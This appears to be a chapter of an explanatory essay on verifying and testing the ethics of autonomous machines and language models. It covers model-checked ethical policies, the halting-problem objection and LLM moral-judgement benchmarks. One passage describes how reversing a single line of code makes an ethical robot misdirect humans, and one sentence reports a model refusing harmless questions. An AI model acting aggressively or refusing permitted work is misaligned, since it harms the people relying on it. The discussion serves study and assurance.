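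The search can become too large, because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. Thirty such facts give more than a billion. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, lists this "state space explosion" and the work of writing the specification as the method's two obvious drawbacks.

Some checkers examine the program itself instead of a separate model. They run it up to a point where the outside world could supply different information, try one possibility, then go back and try the next. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, gives the example of a robot that stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is one. A "belief" is a statement the program has stored as true. The checker runs the program with all four combinations of obstacle and path, and confirms that the robot always tries to stop when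 it believes there is an obstacle.

### An aircraft with ranked principles

To prove that a machine makes ethical choices, engineers need a definition of "ethical" that a checker can use. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues define an *ethical policy* as a pair ⟨E, ≥⟩, where E is a finite set of ethical principles and ≥ ranks them by how bad it is to violate each. The ranking must cover every pair of principles, though two may tie.

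The machine prefers whichever of two plans has the less serious worst violation of its principles. If the worst violations are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that level of seriousness. If those numbers are also equal, it compares the plans at the next level down.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built such a policy into a prototype program for controlling an uncrewed aircraft. In normal flight the program follows the rules of the air. It uses the policy only when it has no plan or its plan has failed. It then asks a route planner for options, each marked with the principles it might violate. The team devised three emergencies with the help of a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Higher numbers mark worse violations:

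| Emergency | Options and the ranks of the principles they might violate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Left, into the runway lights: 1 and 2. Right, towards a member of staff: 1 and 3. Straight on, towards a crewed aircraft: 4 | Left |
| An aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has not helped | Left, against the rules of the air: 2. Back to base: 4. Emergency landing: 2, 3 and 4 | Left, then back to base when that fails too |
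| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | Empty public road: 2 and 4. Field with power lines: 1, 2, 3 and 4. Field with people: 2 and 5 | Road |

In the head-on encounter, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, so the model checker explored every order in which the manoeuvres might succeed or fail. For each of the four principles, it proved that if the chosen plan violates that principle, every plan not yet tried violates a principle at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer and covered 54 states.

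The four properties don't quite prove Dennis and colleagues' summary of the result, which is that the aircraft does something unethical only if its other options are even less ethical. Suppose turning left has failed, and the aircraft then chooses the emergency landing instead of returning to base. That choice is wrong under its policy, because both plans violate the principle ranked 4 and the landing also violates two others, but all four properties would still hold. The team knew it needed further properties to show that the aircraft always picks the best plan, and Dennis reports a check that did so by trying plans with every combination of violations. An assessor should therefore read the exact property that was proved as well as the summary.

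*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the study, adds the qualification that the program picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

The team also used model checking to examine the policy. Dennis and Fisher describe a low-fuel emergency with an empty field as a fourth landing option. The checker varied which sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only when no empty field was available. This is closer to validation, because people first had to decide which landing they wanted.

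The policy itself is crude. It records whether a plan violates a principle but not how badly, so a field with one person counts the same as a field with fifty. Even a small risk to a person outweighs any amount of damage to property. Somebody also has to turn the general principles into specific ones for each emergency, which can change their order. The team's general list ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but its list for the brake failure ranks damage to the runway lights as worse than damage to the aircraft.

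### A governor for Asimov's laws

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes a physical robot whose policy was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. The team chose these laws because they are simple and famous, not because a real robot should follow them.

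The experiments used two small humanoid robots, one of them standing in for a human. They shared an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two objects, one of which the team declared dangerous. The second robot had a governor, an extra layer of software that simulated each task suggested by the robot's ordinary controller. If the "human" seemed to be heading for danger in every simulation, the governor added three tasks in which the robot would walk to a point on the human's path and block the way.

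The governor then compared the tasks two at a time. Under the first law, it chose the task that left the human further from danger. If the two tied, for example because both kept the human at least 1.5 metres from danger, it applied the second law and chose the task that brought the robot closer to its destination. If they tied again, it applied the third law and chose the task that left the robot further from danger.

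An earlier version of the robot added everything up into a single score. The team dropped this partly because arbitrary numbers can make a model checker's search endless. When the robot compares tasks instead, one task can only be better than, worse than or tied with another.

Dennis and Fisher report that the checker gave the governor two or three tasks with every possible combination of comparisons. It proved, for instance, that the governor chose a task that violated the third law only if every other task violated the first or the second.

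A simple count, which is an illustration and not a figure from either paper, shows why such a search is feasible. Under one law, three tasks can be ranked in 13 ways:

- 6 with no ties
- 3 with two tasks tied for best
- 3 with two tasks tied for worst
- 1 with all three tied

Three laws therefore give 13³ = 2,197 combinations. If the checker compared each pair of tasks separately, it would get 27 results per law and 19,683 in all, but most of these are inconsistent. For example, task 1 might beat task 2, task 2 might beat task 3, and task 3 might beat task 1. Then no task is best, and the governor's rule for choosing one does not apply.

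Ten tasks can be ranked in about 102 million ways under each law, which gives about 10²⁴ combinations for three laws. With that many, engineers would need a general proof, like the one for the Pentium's method of division, instead of searching through every combination. Luckcuck notes that such proofs can cover infinitely many states but are harder to learn and to explain to people without a mathematical background.

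Bremner's team also had to write the governor in a form the checker could handle. For example, the instructions for carrying out a choice could not contain loops. Software then translated the governor from the programming language Python into a Java model, and the proof applies to that model. For full assurance, the team recommends a tool that checks the Python code directly.

### Rules that hold by degrees

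Both the aircraft and the governor rate a moral consideration as better, worse or equal. Dyoub and Lisi instead use fuzzy logic, which can represent a patient as partly at risk. Their system estimates how serious the ethical risk is, then applies expert-written rules that match the level of risk to an action.

To check the rules, they turn them into a Petri net. This is a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars for the rules that lead from some statements to others. Tracing the possible routes through the net can reveal four kinds of fault:

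- **Gaps:** a rule depends on a condition that nothing can ever establish.
- **Contradictions:** the rules lead to opposite conclusions.
- **Loops:** a chain of rules leads back to its own starting point.
- **Redundancy:** one rule repeats or is already covered by another.

Contradictions can be hard to spot by eye. Suppose a care robot has three rules. If the patient is drowsy and has missed a dose, the risk is high. If the risk is high and a nurse is on duty, call the nurse. If the patient is drowsy, has missed a dose and a nurse is on duty, don't call the nurse. Each rule may have a sensible reason behind it, but whenever the third rule applies, the first two together require the robot to make the call that the third forbids.

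The SLEEC method for care robots also searches for contradictions between rules. These checks are useful before testing whether the machine follows its rules, but they don't show that the rules are good. A robot whose only rule was "ignore the patient" would pass because it would have no contradictions.

### Two people and a hole

A machine can fail badly in the world even when its rules are consistent and it provably follows them. The clearest example is the robot in *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), which simulated the results of its possible actions and applied a simple rule. If a human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it could take any safe action. Otherwise, it had to take the action that was least dangerous for the human.

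The team tested it with a hole that existed only in software and small mobile robots in place of humans. The "humans" could not detect the hole and headed straight for it, but they swerved to avoid collisions, so the ethical robot could save one by getting in its way. When there was only one "human", the robot succeeded every time.

Then the team added a second human. In a blog post about the trials, Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs. The robot saved one human in 16 of them, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. In videos, it set off towards one human, detected the other, turned round and arrived too late for either. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought that ethicists, not engineers, should write one. A reader replied to the post with a passage from Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot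 that faces two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to it.

The next year, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the robot's decision-making software so that they could check it. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad results, making 65,536 cases: the human or the robot might fall into the hole or be in a collision. They proved that the software chose an action it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it predicted that every other action would too.

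They also checked the whole scenario on a grid of 25 squares and proved that a human never fell if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that person. They could not prove that nobody would fall, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. On the grid, one of the two humans never fell, and the other fell with a probability of about 72%. On the real floor, both fell in 42% of the runs.

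Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot could reach any square in a single step and so could hardly lose time by turning round. The real robot's failure also arose from a series of choices, each of which may have followed the rule when the robot made it. The software looked only one action ahead, and a proof that each choice follows the rule does not show that a series of choices will avoid such a failure.

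#### What the robot takes to be true

Predictions about people are another weak point. The simulation in Bremner's governor assumes that a human walks in a straight line to some object, doesn't know that the object is dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot. A confused patient may do none of these things. The governor might then break the three laws on the ward while still obeying them in its simulation.

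The proofs also assume that the robot's sensors describe the scene correctly, as Luckcuck points out. Dennis and Fisher surveyed implemented ethical reasoning systems and found that the case studies either gathered facts in very simple ways or supplied them ready-made. For example, the designers of an early governor for autonomous weapons explicitly assumed that it could identify targets accurately in the confusion of war.

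Dennis and Fisher suggest verifying a machine's moral reasoning separately from the accuracy of its information. This makes both jobs easier, but a buyer needs both results. Suppose engineers prove that a care robot never overrides a patient it has classed as competent, but the robot wrongly classes one competent patient in 100 as confused. It could then override one in 100 competent patients who refuse their medicine without violating the proved property.

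A monitor can help by checking whether the proof's assumptions hold while the machine runs. Luckcuck describes a design for an autonomous vehicle that comes to a safe stop if another vehicle is closer than the model allows. However, distance is easy to measure, and stopping is usually safe for a car. A care robot has no similarly easy way to measure whether a patient is competent, and if it stops, a patient who has fallen may be left on the floor.

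Crude models are still useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a simple simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field tests. But those were ordinary software bugs, and no simulation or proof of this kind shows that the rules themselves are right. The smart home that would not evacuate, for example, had followed its rules exactly.

### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, turned an ethical robot into a harmful one by changing a single line of its code. Their experiment was a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides the ball. One robot played the human and had to walk to one of two spots, only one of which carried a reward. The other robot, which had the right answer, could do nothing, go to either spot, or point to either.

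The original robot pointed to the right spot whenever the human set off for the wrong one. The researchers then changed the line of code that calculated how desirable each result was. In one version, the robot itself went straight for the reward and sometimes blocked the human's way. Reversing the sign of the human's reward was enough to produce an aggressive version, which directed the human away from the right spot and did nothing if the human was already going wrong.

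Vanderelst and Winfield admit this is hardly surprising, since helping people and harming them require much the same knowledge. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, about users or engineers who can adjust a robot's ethics, and most of all about hackers who might reverse the rules of a whole fleet of cars. They think encryption is unlikely to stop the most determined attackers, and conclude that the risk raises serious doubts about whether safety-critical robots should have explicit ethics at all.

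The experiment supports the worry better than the conclusion. A driverless car without moral rules still has to predict where pedestrians will go in order to avoid them, and a hacker could misuse those predictions too. Vanderelst and Winfield answer that this would be much harder than corrupting a robot with explicit ethics, whose behaviour is concentrated in a few rules. But that concentration also helps defenders, who can rerun a model checker on a few rules in a minute or two, as long as they check the copy the robot is actually using.

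A simple mistake can also reverse a rule, without any hacking. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* prints the code for the brake failure with the ranks backwards, giving 4 to damaging the aircraft itself and 1 to hitting a crewed aircraft. Taken literally, this policy would send the aircraft straight on towards the crewed one. The paper's text gives the right order and reports a left turn, so the error is probably only in the printed code. Bremner and colleagues seem to have made a similar mistake. Their formal definition, as printed, ranks the task that leaves the human closer to danger as the better one, but their explanation describes the opposite.

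If such mistakes were in the working software, a model checker would catch only the first. A policy with its ranks reversed would fail the kind of check used for the aircraft, because the properties proved there refer directly to the more serious principles. The governor's proof, however, starts from comparisons that the checker supplies, so it would still succeed if the code that turned metres into "better" and "worse" had its sign reversed. To find that mistake, somebody would have to run the robot and watch where it went.

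### The halting problem

A more radical objection is that computer science makes such guarantees impossible. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) imagines a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. Civilians gather at the target, and the drone's program must decide whether to abort. If its calculation never ends, the drone will carry out the strike without having decided to. Passamonti argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the program will reach a decision, whereas a human operator would always reach one. He concludes that such a machine cannot be a moral agent.

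His argument relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly report, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and did the opposite, running for ever if the checker predicted that it would stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program.

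Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what a program computes for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The answer to "Does this program ever choose a forbidden action?" differs between programs, so nobody can write an ethics checker that answers it correctly for every program.

However, both theorems rule out only a single procedure that works for all programs. They still allow proofs about particular programs. For example, we can prove that a program that counts to ten and then exits will halt. Passamonti moves from the general claim to the particular one when he describes the halting problem as the impossibility of predicting whether a given machine will solve a given input.

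A designer can also remove the doubt by giving the drone's program one second to decide and making it abort the strike if it runs out of time. The program would then always reach an outcome, though people could still argue about whether aborting is the right default. Passamonti's argument is about machines that learn their morals, and he leaves open how far it applies to machines with written rules. But it fails for many learned systems too, because a neural network that performs a fixed number of calculations for each answer always finishes. His claim about human operators is also doubtful, because people sometimes freeze in emergencies.

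The theorems mean that a hospital cannot buy a universal checker for every supplier's robot, but it can insist on robots designed to be checked. Bremner's team designed for checking by keeping loops out of the governor's instructions.

Such proof is much harder to demand of a learned system. The proofs about the aircraft and the governor refer to beliefs, such as "the human is in danger", that programmers had named and stored in a known place. A network trained on examples seldom has a part that anyone can label "the patient is competent", so an assessor mostly has to test how it treats competent patients.

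## Testing a machine that learned its moral judgement

Engineers could prove things about the aircraft and the governor because programmers had written down the moral rules. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no such rules written into it. Its developers train a neural network on vast amounts of text, adjusting billions of numbers until the network is good at predicting the next word. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. Its moral judgement comes from all those numbers together. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, note that researchers can trace some of the internal steps in smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant facts.

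Some developers write moral principles down. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a long document about the character it should have. An assessor can read it to learn what Anthropic wanted. But Claude does not run the document like a program when it makes a decision, so a proof about the document would not establish how Claude behaves.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that written rules could adequately guide an AI agent that can act in many settings, because it will meet far more situations than anyone can list and any instructions will need interpretation. He accepts that developers could avoid the problem by restricting what agents can do, but thinks this would waste much of their value. Charisi and colleagues had already explained that written rules suit settings that designers can predict, where they allow the machine to be verified before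 anyone uses it. A hospital that chooses a language model for its flexibility gives up that kind of verification and has to examine the model instead, much as a medical school examines its students.

### From the Turing test to the advice column

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether a questioner could tell it from a person in a written conversation. Fifty years later, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a version in which the conversation is about right and wrong. Because a questioner might recognise the machine by its being more moral than a person, they also proposed an alternative in which judges compare the two and pick the less moral one. The machine passes if they don't pick it more often than the person. Passing either test shows only that the machine matched the person it was compared with.

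Susan and Michael Anderson used a harder comparison, with ethicists, to test GenEth, their program that learns principles from ethicists' verdicts. In this "ethical Turing test", ethicists chose between actions in a series of dilemmas, and the Andersons counted how often those choices matched the program's. This is more like an ordinary exam, with the ethicists' choices as the answer key, but the key is less reliable where the ethicists disagree with one another.

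Language models made these tests much easier to run. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults ten pairs of answers to questions about whether and why an act was wrong. GPT-4 had written one answer in each pair and a university student the other. People rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness, but they also told the two apart more often than chance would predict. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the original one, perhaps because its answers were too polished. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people also identified the source more often than chance would predict, but they were right less than 75% of the time, even though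 the models were long-outdated versions of GPT-3.5.

In 2025 Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from GPT-4o with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

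GPT-4o can evidently write advice that ordinary readers like at least as much as a distinguished philosopher's. That is weak evidence that the advice was right, because the raters had no answer key and could only report their impressions, which good writing can improve. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to reduce this problem in a pilot study by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, but then asked people which advice was more useful, which is still a matter of impression. People are also easily led on moral questions. In the trolley experiments, a bare recommendation from ChatGPT swayed them at least as much as one with reasons.

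Someone who writes to an advice column has already noticed a moral problem and described it, but a care robot has to realise for itself that a patient's silence may be a refusal, and then act on that. Lazar distinguishes knowing which actions the reasons support from being disposed to take them, and points out that an agent can have either without the other. Ratings of an agent's advice don't directly measure its disposition to act.

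### Right answers for the right reasons

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published in Nature a roadmap for better tests. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained it to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. The roadmap distinguishes *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them based on morally relevant considerations.

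Suppose two care robots both call a nurse when a patient refuses her heart medicine. One calls because missing the dose is dangerous, and the other calls whenever it hears "no" twice. They perform equally well until a patient says "no" twice to a vitamin pill and the second robot calls a nurse unnecessarily.

A hospital can test only a tiny fraction of the situations the robot will meet. Even if it cares only about what the robot does, it needs some reason to expect good behaviour in the rest. Haas and colleagues think competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance on a large scale. They see three obstacles to testing for it.

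The *facsimile problem* is that an answer that looks right may come from a process that has little to do with moral reasoning. The model may have already read the dilemma and what people have written about it. Testers therefore need new questions for which the obvious answer is wrong. In one of the roadmap's examples, artificial insemination makes a family's relationships very confusing.

*Moral multidimensionality* is the difficulty that many considerations matter at once and change one another's importance. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones affect the machine's verdict.

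The *problem of pluralism* is that moral standards differ between cultures and between fields such as medicine and law. Clever test questions can't solve this problem, and Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for different cultures. As Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, the roadmap also proposes that a model with many kinds of users be able to work with several sets of moral commitments.

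May does not believe current AI systems are morally competent, while Lazar thinks the best ones probably reason about morality better than the median person. Both could be right, since a machine might produce good moral reasoning for the wrong reasons, but an assessor would expect quite different results from the experiments depending on which view they held.

### Changing the wording

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The models chose one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everybody was, nobody was, or there wasn't enough information. Another model then rewrote each post in 11 ways meant to leave the quarrel unchanged, and the four models judged the new versions. Two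 people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

| What changed | Example | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same post again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail | The weather or time of day | 7.5% |
| The point of view | "The main person" instead of "I" | 24.3% |
| The form of the instructions | Explain first, then give a verdict | About 32% |

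Changing trivial details affected the models' verdicts little beyond their ordinary inconsistency, which counts in the models' favour. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, but whether that is a mistake is debatable. Someone who hears about a quarrel from a person involved may sensibly discount part of the story, while a third-person account sounds more neutral. To call a changed verdict an error, the tester has to know that the difference in wording was morally irrelevant, so even a consistency test needs a partial oracle.

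The effect of the instructions is harder to excuse, since who was at fault cannot depend on whether the model explains its verdict before or after giving it. Only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict under all three ways of asking. That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took it from a smaller sample balanced between four of the verdicts, and that sample may contain more contested cases than usual. One of the three ways let the models answer freely, so another model had to sort those answers into the five verdicts. Two people who did the same sorting agreed only 66% of the time. The four models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind today's best.

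Small additions to the narrator's story shifted the models' verdicts in predictable directions. The models blamed her more if she mentioned that most people she had talked to thought she had overreacted. They often also blamed her more if she said she didn't think she had done anything wrong. A care robot that judged this way could treat two patients differently because one was better at telling her story.

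Verdicts changed most in morally ambiguous cases, and a model that gave different answers to the same post was more likely to change its verdict when the wording changed. As a precaution, the robot could put each question to its model several times and pass the case to a nurse if the answers differed. This would not catch a model that was consistently wrong.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models' moral judgements match people's could not be upheld.

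#### Putting wrongs in order

Wasson and colleagues looked for a more basic kind of consistency. An agent that ranks wrongs must be *transitive*, meaning that if it holds that A is worse than B and B is worse than C, it must hold that A is worse than C. No scale of wrongness could lead a robot to judge that leaving a patient in pain is worse than overriding her refusal, that overriding her refusal is worse than revealing her secret, and that revealing her secret is worse than leaving her in pain.

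The researchers gave five models pairs of short stories covering seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked which was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 altogether. They read off the probability the model assigned to each answer instead of asking each question many times.

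- In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking.
- In 8 sets, they fitted a single ranking with a probability of at least 90% for every pair.
- In 13 sets, the probabilities were consistent with a model that switched between several rankings, as a model that accommodated several moral outlooks might.

Consistent rankings in 36 of 60 sets are far more than chance would produce. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, and tossing a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking only 7!/2²¹ of the time, or about once in 416 attempts. The models' choices clearly had some order, but it was unstable. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which story came first changed the ranking or the places where it broke down. At one level of severity, the swap moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with a consistent ranking in 10 of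 its 12 sets, but it gave the same results in both orders at only three of the six levels. People's moral choices also depend on order and framing, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers who average a model's answers before looking for a ranking can miss all this. A made-up example shows how. Each figure is the probability that the model calls the first wrong worse than the second:

| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
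|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B worse than C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| A worse than C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In set 1 the model's judgements are circular: A is worse than B, B than C, and C than A. In set 2 it reverses all three. Yet the averages give a tidy ranking of A, B, C. Something similar happened in the experiment when Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets. Four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, but for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the individual sets.

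All five models had to answer without reasoning first, though people would want a care robot to reason before making a difficult decision. Models that reason before answering may well do better.

### Knowing the reasons and defending them

Other evidence is more favourable to the models. *MoReBench* (2025) introduced a test with 1,000 dilemmas, for which philosophers had written marking schemes listing the points a good analysis should make. Models' answers typically covered only 60–75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought the comparison was unfair because the philosophers were asked to list what mattered and the models to write an answer, which can be good without mentioning everything. So they asked models to write marking schemes too.

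| Model | Philosophers' points covered in its answers | Philosophers' points covered in its marking schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' schemes also included points that the philosophers had left out. In a comparison of 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's scheme and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' work broke the test's own rule that the criteria should be general. Correcting this raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 percentage points.

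This is good evidence that the original test underestimated the models. But the two small Llama models at the bottom of the table list nearly as many of the philosophers' points as the leading models do, and still write much weaker answers. Listing moral considerations must therefore be fairly easy, and good models differ from poor ones in how well they choose among those considerations and weigh them. A care robot that could name every reason for and against calling a nurse, for example, would still have to decide whether to call. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that moral reasoning isn't a matter of naming as many considerations as possible.

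Most tests also use ready-made scenarios that highlight the moral features, a practice Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Discerning What Matters*. They want to test whether a model can pick out those features for itself and recognise when it needs more information. Both skills matter on a ward, where nobody may have mentioned the most important fact, such as whether the patient has already had her medicine.

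#### Agreement with the public

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. People around the world had already made 40 million decisions on these dilemmas. A model ten times larger was on average about 21% closer to the human preferences, and models that reasoned at length before answering were closer still.

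But this is progress towards what people prefer, which may not be what is right. In the original experiment people tended to spare the young over the old. A model that shared this preference would score well on Takemoto's measure but break the German commission's rule against distinguishing between people by age. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a general confusion between predicting how a population would judge a case and deriving a judgement from moral principles, although a model could succeed at either task and fail at the other.

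#### Cross-examination

Henselmans and colleagues tested whether a model could defend whatever verdict it reached, which requires no answer key. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas chosen for their ambiguity. A language model acting as judge identified the type of argument each model had used and asked it the standard critical questions for that type. For example, if a robot said it called the nurse to keep a patient safe, the judge might ask whether there was another way to do that, and whether calling the nurse had drawbacks that the robot ignored. Two judges then scored the answers on whether the claims were acceptable and relevant, and whether together they gave enough reason for the conclusion.

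Every model did well above the minimum on all three. Defences failed mostly because their reasons were insufficient, and the ones that failed this way tended to hedge heavily. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed.

The researchers also separated the reasoning that a model produced before its verdict from the justification it gave afterwards. Every model defended its reasoning better than its justification. For every model whose reasoning they could compare, the two used different types of argument in at least 20% of dilemmas. For instance, a model might weigh the consequences in its reasoning, then cite a rule in its justification. People do this too, but an assessor who reads only the justification may not learn how the model reached its decision. The reasoning is not wholly dependable evidence either, because the makers of Claude and Gemini release only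 a summary of it.

A good defence doesn't show that a verdict was right, although a hospital would want one when a patient's family complains. The method deliberately allows two models to reach opposite verdicts and both score highly, and a skilled advocate can make a good case for a bad decision. The judges were also versions of Claude and GPT, so they may share the blind spots of the models they were marking.

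### Getting easy questions right every time

Most of these experiments use hard cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. None of the questions is about morality, but the exam is useful here because it measures how far a single success can be trusted, which moral tests seldom do.

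The test contains 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ in details but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would answer a question correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

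| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one try and by 29 points over 16 tries. Part of the 29-point gap comes from Opus refusing to answer some harmless questions.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its mistakes cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. It is therefore dependable on the other questions, but asking a question again will seldom expose a mistake, because the model will usually repeat it. For the average model, about half the shortfall came from questions it always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes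 got wrong.

A second model is of limited use as a check because different models tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of four question versions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that version, and 11 across the other three combined. Knight and Leveson had earlier found the same pattern in separately written programs.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these failure rates are higher than we should expect in ordinary use. Human volunteers, who tried one question from each family, were right 90.8% of the time, which is worse than the best models' average on a single try.

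About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of a puzzle without noticing that a crucial detail had changed. Haas and colleagues fear this second kind of mistake in moral tests. A robot that has learned that patients may refuse their medicine could overlook the one detail that makes a particular refusal different.

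### Ten thousand dilemmas without an error

Suppose a supplier tests its model on 10,000 moral dilemmas and the model gets every one right. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000, using the formula for a run without failures, 3/n. If the supplier's robots make a million such decisions a day nationwide, they could still make up to 300 errors a day.

The true number may be far lower than 300 a day, and human carers might make more mistakes than that, but the test cannot rule out 300. To bring the limit down to one error a day, the supplier would have to test the machine on 3 million dilemmas without a mistake. The figure of 300 also depends on three assumptions that moral tests rarely satisfy.

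#### Cases that resemble one another

The formula assumes that each dilemma is a separate piece of evidence, but a supplier who needs 10,000 dilemmas is more likely to write 100 and produce 100 variations of each by changing names, ages and medicines. Takemoto's 10,000 scenarios, for example, come from varying nine factors. If each factor had only two settings, there would be 512 basic combinations.

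A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the damage. If n cases come in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group go together, the cases are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here n is 10,000 and m is 100:

| Similarity within groups (ρ) | Equivalent independent cases | Upper limit on error rate | Errors allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
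| 0 (none) | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 1 (complete) | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |

A value of 0.1 is realistic. Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues, found values between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models. The value for moral dilemmas might be higher or lower, and the supplier can't find out from a perfect score, because it needs some errors to see whether they cluster. The supplier needs more stories, since more variations of the same 100 would help very little.

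#### Cases that differ from the ward

The formula also holds only if the test is a random sample of the decisions the robot will face. Suppose one decision in 100 concerns a frightened, slightly confused patient who refuses her medicine, and the test contains no such cases because they are awkward to write. The robot could get every one of them wrong, making 10,000 errors a day, and still have its perfect score.

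If the test included difficult cases in proportion to how often they occur, there would be 100 of them. Even if the machine judged all 100 correctly, that would support an upper limit of only 3% on its error rate for that group, however good the overall result is. A hospital should therefore ask for a test with many more difficult cases than their share of daily decisions, and for a separate result for each kind of patient.

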